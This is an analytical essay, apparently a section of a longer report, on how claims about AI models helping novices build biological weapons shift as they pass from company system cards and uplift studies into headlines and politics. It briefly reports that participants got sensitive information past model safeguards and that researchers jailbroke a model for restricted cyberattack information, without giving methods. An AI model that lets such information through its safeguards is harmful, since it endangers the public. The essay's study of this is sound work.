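Checking the stronger versions requires evidence of what people can do with the models, preferably from someone other than the companies that sell them. For the models of 2024 and 2025, the best evidence comes from a difficult virology exam and two studies, published in February 2026, that compared novices working with and without AI. Novices answering questions at a computer did much better with AI, but in a laboratory, the researchers found no clear increase in the number who completed the work.

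### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how well a model can help troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. A high score therefore shows practical knowledge that any virologist could use, and is only indirect evidence that the model can help with weapons.

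Each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it picks out all the true ones, as Zhang, Knight and colleagues explain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). Someone guessing at random would get a four-statement question right about once in 16 tries. Expert virologists, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI and their colleagues, averaged about 22%.

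Götting and colleagues, who introduced the test in 2025, reported a score of 43.8% for OpenAI's o3, released that April. SecureBio later reported 42% for o3 when comparing it with GPT-5. The model also beat 94% of the virologists on questions from their own specialties, according to *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), a post for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. So a headline saying AI could answer practical virology questions better than most experts would have been true by spring 2025.

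The experts got nearly four out of five questions wrong, though, so beating them is less impressive than it sounds. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes an AI model for programmers that scored about as well as the experts on this test and a similar one about human pathogens. Few people would consider that model a biological threat because of those scores.

### Novices in a laboratory

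*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial much closer to what the companies' thresholds describe. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in an equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to work on five tasks that stand in for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. About half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, with chatbots blocked. The others could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the companies' separate safety filters switched off.

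The study mainly measured how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did, as did five of the 76 without it. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that would fit the data, is very wide. It runs from people with AI succeeding about a quarter as often as people without it to succeeding 2.6 times as often.

There were some signs that AI helped. On a task that involved growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After the trial, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times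 as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

The trial was too small given how few people completed the core tasks. The researchers had assumed that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete them. Far fewer did, which left only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They still concluded in the abstract that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. That claim is stronger than the main result supports, because a 2.6-fold increase would be substantial.

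The result still surprised people who had expected AI to make a large difference. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. One of the trial's authors wrote in the METR post that several people somewhat lowered their estimates of the current risk after seeing the results.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems that required no laboratory work. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with only the internet scored 5.1%, and novices with AI scored 27.7%, above the experts' average. The novices with AI also beat the experts on a test about human pathogens, but not on one about molecular biology.

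| | Laboratory trial | Computer study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates | 57 novices, 47 of them with science or engineering backgrounds |
| Comparison | AI and internet against internet alone | AI and internet against internet alone |
| Time | 39 sessions of four hours | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks |
| Models | Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 models, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added late | o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 after its release, and others |
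| Main result | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without | Over 17% accuracy with AI, about 5% without |
| Uncertainty (95% interval) | 0.24 to 2.62 times the success rate | 2.63 to 6.87 times the odds of a right answer |

The computer study has a much clearer result, but its headline number is easy to misread. Zhang and colleagues wrote in their abstract that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate". That figure is an odds ratio, which compares how many right answers each group gave for every wrong one. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times as high. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, repeated "4.16 times more accurate" without explaining that the figure is an odds ratio.

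The evidence from the virology test is also weaker than one might expect from 57 participants. Only ten of them, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with AI and without it. The researchers randomly assigned only the other 47, who did programming tasks. Some participants already had experience testing language models, so they may have been better at using them than most novices.

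People with AI did no better than people without it on one long virology problem. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the key paper for that problem, and they suspect this removed much of AI's advantage because nobody needed help finding the right source.

They also wrote in the abstract that 89.6% of participants with AI "reported little difficulty" getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. In the results section, the same figure is the share who gave "no indication of difficulty", which could include participants who had trouble but didn't mention it. The finding is still a reason to doubt that refusals alone would have stopped a determined novice in 2025.

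### How a model can pass the exam without helping much in the laboratory

Novices don't get the full benefit of a model's ability, even before they start laboratory work. On the virology test, o3 alone scored 43.8%, while novices with access to o3 and other models scored 27.7%. Participants in the computer study often did worse than the models would have done alone, because they didn't always ask for the right help or accept a correct answer.

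The exam questions are also easier to work with than a real problem, because an expert has already noticed what matters, described it in technical language and listed the possible explanations. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which details to mention, and may not recognize a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues think this is one reason their results differ from the exam scores. In their trial, the models often recommended incorrect materials for one of the core tasks, and the AI group requested the correct ones about as often as the internet group did.

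Some laboratory skills are hard to convey in writing. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Finally, if AI helps people with the early stages of a laboratory project but most of them get stuck later at the hardest step, it can improve nearly every measure of progress without changing the number who finish. The trial showed roughly this pattern, but there were only nine successes in total, so chance may also have hidden a real improvement.

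### The case that the companies were too reassuring

Most retellings in 2024 and 2025 made the companies' statements more alarming, but the blog Planned Obsolescence argued in autumn 2024 that OpenAI's statement about o1 was not alarming enough. OpenAI based its reassurance about non-experts on the claim that o1 could not replace laboratory skills, and its evidence for that claim came from three multiple-choice tests.

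The blog argues that for a test to show that a model is unable to help novices, the test must be clearly easier than helping them, and the model must do clearly badly on it.

| Test | o1-preview | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in laboratory protocols | 81% | About 79%, using the internet |
| Know-how that seldom appears in print | 69.1%, in a near-final version | OpenAI gave no figure |
| Planning experiments that copy and combine DNA | 39.4%, in a near-final version | 60%, using specialized software |

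OpenAI had not mentioned that o1-preview did about as well as experts on the first test. The second test had no expert score, so nobody could tell whether o1-preview's 69.1% was good or bad. o1-preview fell short of the experts on the third, but it lacked the software they had used, and a novice might have got more out of the model by breaking each problem into parts. An earlier model, GPT-4o, gave some reason to think so. According to Planned Obsolescence, it had scored close to zero on a set of long biology questions when working alone, but had apparently raised novices' scores from 20–30% to 50–70%.

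The blog's author could not tell whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of "high" risk and doubted that OpenAI could either, but did not claim that the model could help novices make a weapon. I think this doubt was justified. OpenAI could have written that it had found no evidence of meaningful help for non-experts, but its tests couldn't support "do not enable". In December, it reported results from a harder version of the protocol test, on which every model scored below the median scientist. Those results gave the statement a better basis after the fact.

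OpenAI was also preparing a laboratory test with Los Alamos National Laboratory, but released o1-preview before finishing the test. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a routine experiment, some with o1 and the internet and others with the internet alone. The two groups' results did not differ significantly, but a pilot this small could have missed even a large effect.

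The same criticism applies to o3. OpenAI said in April and June 2025 that o3 was below its High threshold, although the model had outscored nearly all the virologists on their own subject. According to the METR post, companies used to rely on models doing worse than experts in such tests to help rule out a risk. The tests could no longer help with this once the models did better. The laboratory trial, which included o3, later gave some support to OpenAI's judgement, but the company did not have those results when it made its statements.

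A trial may also underestimate what a motivated person could do. Participants could use AI only during study hours, and 40% of those who had it never uploaded an image, although many laboratory problems are easier to show than to describe. People may learn to use the models better over time, or build tools that make them more useful. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The METR post leaves open whether trials like this overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

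### The case that the companies' tests say little about danger

Ho and Berg's 2025 review for Epoch AI found that the companies' biology tests were weak evidence of danger from amateurs. Hong and colleagues cite the review when they argue that exams don't measure hands-on skill or the difficulty of carrying out a plan.

Their trial strengthens the argument. Anyone predicting its outcome from exam scores alone would probably have expected a large gain, as the forecasters did. A journalist who treats an exam score as proof that a model can help an amateur build a weapon makes the same inference with less justification.

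But a test too weak to show that a model is dangerous can't show that it is safe either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that experts at a June 2025 meeting discussed both mistakes, and it advises policymakers to avoid "overconfidence in either direction". One participant observed that research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models from 2022.

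Better trials can't fully solve this timing problem. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and AI companies launched four new leading models while it ran. A company that waited for such evidence before adding safeguards would always be acting on results for an older model. This supports the companies' use of precautionary classifications.

Both 2026 studies also leave out experts. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that LLM help for experts matters more than help for novices and will come first. OpenAI's finding about o1 concerned experts, so a trial of novices can't refute it. The post's title presents a result that was not statistically significant as a finding of no effect.

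### What this means for the headlines

Firstpost's headline that o1 "can create bioweapons" was false as written, because the model could not carry out laboratory work. If the headline meant that o1 enabled ordinary people to create such weapons, it was unsupported. OpenAI's tests did not rule out that o1 could give novices some help, but neither those tests nor the Los Alamos pilot showed that o1 would enable them to make a weapon.

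The claim that Claude Opus 4 "makes it easier" for terrorists to create bioweapons is harder to judge, because "easier" could mean a small improvement at one stage. Opus 4 was among the models in both studies, and novices with AI answered more questions correctly and seem to have got further in the laboratory. But the studies measured the effect of several models together, and only 11% of participants in the computer study used Opus 4. The studies do not show how much Opus 4 itself helped, or that it would have brought anyone closer to a working weapon.

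*Fortune*'s headline about ChatGPT agent has a similar problem with the word "aid". The agent could probably help with some steps, given the experts' assessments in OpenAI's system card and the results for other models of that summer. But Nolan's article explained the ability as meaningful help for novices in creating a biological threat. In that sense the headline was unproven when *Fortune* published it, because no independent study had shown that the agent could provide such help. The 2026 studies did not prove it later, since neither lists the agent among its models.

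The laboratory trial also does not show that Anthropic and OpenAI were wrong to say they could not rule out the risk. Its results are compatible with anything from no benefit to a considerable one, and the companies had expressed roughly the same uncertainty.

### Has "treated as" become "meets"?

By September 2026 both companies had much more capable models. The newer models' results can't make a headline from 2024 or 2025 true, but they show whether the companies still describe biology as an open question.

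The overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that Astra "meets our Critical threshold" in cybersecurity but makes no comparable statement about biology. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 48% on its test of faults in unpublished laboratory protocols, above the 36% that marks a strong expert. SecureBio measured 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, its highest score to date, after excluding questions that Astra refused to answer. The Critical level in biology concerns new threats. OpenAI assessed it with four tests of how well a model predicts the results of biological experiments, and Astra missed the company's provisional mark on all four.

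Anthropic has come closer to saying that a model "meets" a threshold. Its 2026 threshold CB-1 describes roughly the same ability as the old CBRN-3, but only for chemical and biological weapons. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that "we treat the model as having 'CB-1' capabilities", and in July it used the same verb for Claude Opus 5. It made a stronger statement in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1: "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". The company explained that this means the model "could meaningfully help" someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and said it held the judgement with some uncertainty.

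The main text is more cautious. Anthropic wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold, and that Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable than models it had "conservatively treated" as passing. Later in the document, it concluded that Mythos 5.1's capabilities "may cross" the threshold. A reporter could therefore quote the same document accurately to say that the model has the capabilities, is treated as having them, or may have them.

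The biology results don't explain why the summary became firmer. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, far above the experts' 22% but slightly below the 59% of Mythos 5, which Anthropic had only treated as if it had the ability. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two long virology tasks, passing the 0.80 mark on both, but Claude Opus 4 had already scored 0.83 on the first task in 2025, in the best of five attempts. Biology experts who had questioned both Mythos models rated the newer one as equally helpful or less so. They also found that it gave overoptimistic plans and made errors that less knowledgeable users tended to miss, which matters because the threshold is about novices.

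Anthropic does not apply the stronger description to every new model. In the model card for Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable 2026 model, Anthropic described the help it would give to people who otherwise couldn't make biological weapons as "limited". The judgement about Mythos 5.1 concerns the underlying model. The general public gets Claude Fable 5.1, the same model with additional safeguards, and Anthropic believes its protections keep the risk of catastrophe low, though not negligible.

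Outside the company, "treat" had already become "meets". *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said that in the Mythos 5 card Anthropic "states that the model meets" the CB-1 threshold, but Anthropic had written only that it was treating the model as meeting it.

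## Who changed the meaning, and at what stage?

People outside the companies removed most of the hedges, but the companies supplied much of the stronger wording. A statement about a model and biological weapons can change at six stages. It begins in the company's document, and staff restate it in interviews and posts. A reporter writes an article about it, and an editor often writes the headline. Other outlets repost or summarize the article, and politicians and campaigners use these versions in their arguments. Many statements skip some of these stages.

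Each row below gives an early version that went beyond its source.

| Case | Source wording | First stronger version | Stage and who | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 study, 2024 | People looked up information and wrote answers | "mild uplift in biological threat creation accuracy" | Document: OpenAI | Nobody had created a threat |
| o1, 2024 | Help for experts with "operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat" | Experts' ability to create bioweapons "meaningfully improved" | Article: *Financial Times* | "Planning" and "known" |
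| Opus 4 trial, 2025 | Novices wrote plans, using a model without safeguards | "you could try to synthesize something like COVID" | Company interview: Kaplan | The written task and the special version |
| Opus 4 safeguards, 2025 | "precautionary and provisional action" | Level 3 means the model "poses 'significantly higher risk'" | Article: Axios | The precaution |
| *TIME* on Opus 4, 2025 | "might be capable of helping would-be terrorists" | "makes it easier for terrorists" | Reposts and summaries: Coffey | "Might" |
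| OpenAI's forecast, June 2025 | "upcoming AI models" would reach High | "AI can help amateurs with no formal training" | Article: ZME Science | The future tense and the basic training |
| ChatGPT agent, 2025 | No "definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" | "has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development" | Headline: *Fortune* | The lack of definitive evidence |
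| Refusals, 2025 | Two Claude models refused 13 and 12 of 24 questions | American models "consistently refuse those same requests" | Political use: Stevens | The questions Claude answered |
| Altman's remarks, 2025 | Existing models' "bio capability" was "getting quite significant" | The ability to create biothreats was becoming "quite significant" | Political use: Gounardes and Bores | The weapon scenario needed superintelligence |
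| California's expert report, 2025 | "unclear but growing evidence" | "the growing evidence" | Political use: Wiener | "Unclear" |
| Executives' letter, 2026 | "a real possibility" that a barrier "will meaningfully erode" | AI "is making it too easy to design and create bioweapons" | Headline: *Fortune* | The possibility and the future tense |
| Claude Mythos 5, 2026 | "we treat the model as having 'CB-1' capabilities" | Anthropic "states that the model meets" the threshold | Reposts and summaries: a LessWrong post | "Treat" |

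These cases are examples of how meaning changes. Counting the rows in the table can't show how often each group gets such statements wrong, because the cases are not a sample of all coverage and the table leaves out the accurate reports.

The rows suggest that the meaning changed in different ways at different stages. In the two cases where a company made the first change, it enlarged the task from looking something up or writing a plan to creating a threat or synthesizing a virus. Open questions were presented as findings only later, mostly in articles, headlines and summaries.

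The writers who removed the uncertainty often used the companies' own words. The *Financial Times* and *Fortune* both explained an OpenAI rating by quoting or paraphrasing the company's definition. Axios read Anthropic's safety level as a measure of danger, which is how Anthropic had described its levels in 2023.

### The comparison with health news

Researchers at Cardiff University asked the same question about health stories in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014), a study in the medical journal *BMJ*. They collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the papers behind them and 668 news stories. They treated each paper as the baseline and looked for three kinds of exaggeration. One was advice to readers that was more direct than the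 paper's. Another was a stronger claim about cause, such as "wine increases cancer risk" when the researchers had found only that the two go together. The third was a conclusion about people drawn from research on animals, cells or simulations.

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated when the release did | News that exaggerated when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
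| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animals to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Applying these rates to the number of stories in each group suggests that between 71% and 86% of the exaggerated stories followed a press release that had already exaggerated. Sumner and colleagues assigned most of the responsibility to scientists because they usually approve the releases. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the releases misled the reporters. Something in a paper could have led the press officer and the reporter to exaggerate independently.

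Kaplan's interview fits this pattern well. Kaplan, a senior scientist at the developer, gave both a vivid and a careful version of the result, and newsletters repeated the vivid one more often. OpenAI's summary of the GPT-4 study also fits. It shifted from finding information to creating a weapon, and several headlines copied that shift.

The comparison fails for the statements that changed most. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent and Anthropic's announcement of Opus 4 were cautious, like the releases in the last column, for which only 10% to 18% of news stories exaggerated. If technology reporters behaved like health reporters, most stories about a cautious announcement would also be cautious. That may be true, but nobody appears to have counted how many were.

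AI developers' statements also differ from university press releases in that they don't summarize research other scientists have reviewed. The developer runs the tests, judges the results and announces them. A retelling that goes beyond a system card could therefore be closer to the truth than the card, as critics of OpenAI's reassurance about o1 and novices might argue. Sumner and colleagues acknowledged a similar problem with journal papers, some of which may be too cautious. They also didn't study the kinds of statement that caused the most trouble here, such as a precaution or a failure to rule something out.

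In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens (2021) found that American news outlets, on average, made scientific findings sound less certain than the abstracts did. They trained a language model on human ratings of how certain a sentence sounds, then compared 6,586 findings in abstracts with the news descriptions of them. Wührl and colleagues' finding that certainty differed in 60% of pairs is therefore not evidence that 60% of retellings exaggerate.

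Some retellings of the AI statements were also more reassuring than the originals. Quartz said that GPT-4 posed no risk, and Enterprise AI World changed "no definitive evidence" to "no evidence".

### Whether caution costs attention

A developer or press officer might leave out a caveat for fear that reporters will ignore the story. The Cardiff group tested in three ways whether caveats reduce news coverage and found little evidence that they do.

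The first test used existing press releases. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) added 534 releases from leading journals to the team's collection of university releases. Only about one release in seven had a relevant caveat. Among releases about correlations, 63% of those with a caveat got news coverage, compared with 47% of those without. Among releases with health advice, 48% of those with a caveat got coverage, compared with 56% of those without, a difference that could easily have been chance. When a release about a correlation included a caveat, 46% of the resulting stories had one, compared with 10% when the release had none.

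When releases included caveats, some stories kept them, but more than half omitted them. These releases may also have differed from the others in other ways, such as by describing more interesting research.

In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) randomly chose which of 312 releases from nine press offices would receive suggested changes. Some suggestions were about wording, such as replacing "increases" with "may increase" for a correlation. Others added a sentence saying that the study could not show cause. The press offices were free to refuse. Among releases assigned wording suggestions, 56% of the resulting news headlines matched the strength of the evidence, compared with 52% for the other releases. In both sets, 55% of releases received news coverage.

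The effect was small partly because many of the releases in the comparison groups were already cautious. When the researchers grouped releases by their final wording, 60% of headlines matched the evidence if the release did, compared with 32% if it didn't. This difference is much larger, but the comparison loses the benefit of random assignment. Press offices can apparently change their practice. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that the rate of overstated causal claims in releases fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after the first Cardiff paper came out. The fall may have had other causes.

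*Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019) describes four experiments in which people saw news reports with and without caveats. Participants thought the researchers sounded more cautious when there was a caveat, but found the stories just as interesting and easy to follow. In a mock newsroom, journalism students were no less willing to publish press releases with caveats or qualified headlines. However, the paper cites a Dutch study in which caveats were linked to slightly less coverage.

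None of these stories was about biological weapons, where the frightening version may have a larger advantage over the cautious one. A story about a vitamin is also still newsworthy after a writer adds "may", whereas "company can't tell whether its chatbot is dangerous" is arguably less newsworthy than "company says its chatbot is dangerous". CNBC did report the first version, however.

Bott and colleagues put the caveat at the end, but they had asked participants to read the whole text. Samuel, Williams and Gardner (2015), in *UK science press officers, professional vision and the generation of expectations*, found that press officers cared whether a release contained a caveat but not necessarily where it appeared. Journalists have repeatedly pointed out that the public is unlikely to finish an article, so readers of *Fortune*'s report on ChatGPT agent may have missed OpenAI's caveat, which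 was well below the headline.

Even accurate wording near the top can mislead. Gershman and Ullman (2023) found in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements* that people who read that one thing "is associated with an increased risk of" another tend to infer that the first causes the second. Readers told that a company "cannot rule out" a danger may likewise infer that it has found one, though the study didn't test that phrase.

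### Summaries written by AI

Many people now read news and research through chatbot summaries, adding another stage at which a claim can lose its hedge. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three changes: dropping a quantity, so that a result about some patients became one about patients in general; changing a result from past to present tense; and turning a finding into a recommendation.

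DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 broadened the conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. Claude models broadened them least, and their summaries of abstracts were not significantly broader than the originals. Asking for accuracy did not help. On 100 medical abstracts, ChatGPT-4o's summaries drew broad conclusions more often than the originals did, by 45 percentage points with a simple request and by 60 when the researchers told it to avoid inaccuracies.

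Peters and Chin-Yee also compared OpenAI and DeepSeek models' summaries of full medical articles with human experts' summaries. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

The change of tense is the closest parallel to the AI cases, because turning "will soon" into "can" is the same error. But the study counts any such change as an overgeneralization, even if the evidence justifies it. The models also date from 2023 to early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about the summaries people get from late-2026 models.

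It is hard to trace any particular distortion to an AI tool. Benzinga's partly AI-written article on o1 left out the words "planning" and "known", but the *Financial Times* had already dropped both, so the tool may have summarized its source accurately.

### The dispute over motives

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation about motives. In October 2025 he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means getting the government to write rules that serve a company instead of the public. Sacks said Anthropic was to blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

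Jack Clark, whose post Sacks was answering, called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark said that Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects and stated its disagreements factually. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine, and argued that simple rules now could prevent harsher ones later.

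A week after the accusation, Dario Amodei gave a longer reply in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He wrote that Anthropic preferred a national standard but had supported California's SB 53 because Congress was moving too slowly. He also said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the law's exemption for smaller companies, and that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers.

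The exemption answers the charge about startups well, but it is a weaker answer to the broader charge, because a law that makes large competitors publish safety frameworks adds little burden for Anthropic, which already publishes one. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a different complaint that November, after Anthropic disclosed an AI-driven cyberattack and Senator Chris Murphy called for regulation. The Decoder reported that LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into rules that would shut out freely downloadable models.

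The biology cases partly support these critics. Kaplan's remark about COVID was more frightening than the test results justified, and Clark's testimony to Congress made DeepSeek's models sound more dangerous than Anthropic's own scores indicated. But a company using fear of bioweapons to get regulation would be unlikely to have left its best material, the uncertainty about Opus 4, out of that testimony.

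A company can give the same warning out of sincere worry or commercial interest, so evidence that Anthropic benefits from a warning doesn't show that the warning is false or insincere.

Developers also have reasons to be vague. A company that says it "cannot rule out" a danger can later point to that warning if something goes wrong, without having claimed that the danger was real. A definite finding that a model helps novices make weapons could hurt sales or attract lawsuits. And because a model whose risk is undetermined gets the same safeguards as one above the threshold, companies have little reason to spend money to settle the question. These incentives don't make the 2025 hedges dishonest. The test results were mixed, and the laboratory trial published the next year also left the question open.

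The simplest explanation for reporters' changes is the need to be brief and direct. Sumner and colleagues wrote in 2016 that press officers' small exaggerations may come from an effort to use simpler language and fewer words. Brevity explains the loss of "operational planning" better than the loss of "may", which takes up almost no space. The division of work in newsrooms probably matters too. Adams and colleagues note that the headline is normally written by a sub-editor, who is one step further from the source than the journalist. That could explain why *Fortune*'s headlines about ChatGPT agent and the executives' letter were both stronger than the articles.

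Advocates' aims affect which words they keep. Coffey and the sponsors of New York's law wanted readers to see a present danger, and they strengthened the statements they quoted. The Nuclear Threat Initiative was praising OpenAI's foresight, and House Democrats wanted the threat to look distant. Both had reason to keep the uncertainty in the original statements, and they kept it.

### Safety disclosures and export limits

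Anthropic itself has used safety findings to argue for limits on exports. In March 2025 it asked the White House to tighten export controls on advanced chips and to oversee the testing of models for national security risks (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*). In testimony that June, Clark presented DeepSeek's results on biological weapons questions alongside a request for tighter chip controls. Anthropic later called strict export controls a crucial next step after the administration's AI Action Plan.

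A year later, on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's own models, barring foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to comply. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America* compared Amodei to the boy who cried wolf. It argued that Anthropic's warnings had backfired on the country because the government was now applying such controls to OpenAI's models too, which could slow innovation.

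The public evidence does not show that disclosures about biology led to the order. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the order to a warning from Amazon's chief executive, fears about cyberattacks and suspected Chinese access. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to provide restricted information about cyberattacks. Sacks also said the problem was a jailbreak that Amodei had refused to fix.

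Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter that gave no specific reason. The company understood the concern to be a narrow jailbreak, which had revealed a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Neither the description of the letter nor the company's explanation of the concern mentions biological weapons.

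Biology could still appear in the government's reasoning. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the government published neither the order nor its legal basis. The most likely basis was a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company it needs a license for activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Four House members from both parties asked the department for its legal authority and technical evaluations, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo. By July 1 the government had relaxed the controls and Anthropic had restored access, *Fortune* (2026) reported.

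Anthropic's warnings may have had a less direct effect. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same risk because they had not exceeded Mythos's level of capability. Officials could have formed that view partly from what Anthropic had published, although the official didn't say so. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told reporters that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government.

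### Which wordings survived

Some hedges lasted much better than others.

| Wording | Kept by | Lost or changed by |
|---|---|---|
| "Upcoming" or "next" models | Axios, Jackson, Nolan, SiliconANGLE | ZME Science |
| "On the cusp" | Gounardes, Bommasani and colleagues, thezvi | No clear case in 2025 |
| "Not yet determined" | CNBC | Axios |
| "No definitive evidence that" | Teran, AI Agent Index | *Fortune*'s headline, Semafor, Enterprise AI World |
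| "Treat as" | Semafor | Live Science, a LessWrong post |
| "Known" threat | Saunders, The Decoder, Gounardes | *Financial Times*, Benzinga, Firstpost |

"On the cusp" probably survived because it is vivid and affirms something about where a model stands. "Next" survived because it was the news. "Known" looks like a minor adjective to readers who don't know that new threats belong to a different risk level. "No definitive evidence that" is easy to cut from the front of a quotation. These explanations are only guesses because there are so few examples.

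Intelligence agencies and climate scientists have tried to solve a related problem by agreeing on what their words mean. In 1951, American intelligence analysts called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, later asked colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. American intelligence agencies now assign probability ranges to words such as "likely", and tell analysts not to state the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the evidence in the same sentence.

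The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines its probability terms similarly, but definitions alone don't work very well. Budescu and colleagues (2009) asked volunteers to put numbers on these terms, and the answers often differed from the official meanings even when the volunteers could look them up. Printing the numerical range beside each term helped. Pei and Jurgens cite this work as evidence for using numbers. In their own data, the number of hedging words only partly explained how certain a sentence sounded.

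The most useful lesson for AI developers is probably to separate likelihood from confidence. A company that writes "cannot rule out" could add a rough estimate of the chance that a model meets the threshold, and say how little evidence supports that estimate. The number would be a judgement, and a headline writer might quote it without that caveat, but readers would no longer have to guess the odds the company had in mind.

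The health research suggests putting the caveat in the announcement itself, near the top. Grammar can also make the caveat harder to drop. OpenAI could have written that its tests "did not settle the agent's effect on a novice's ability to make a known biological weapon". That is clumsier than the sentence it published, but cutting the opening would not leave a claim that the agent helps.
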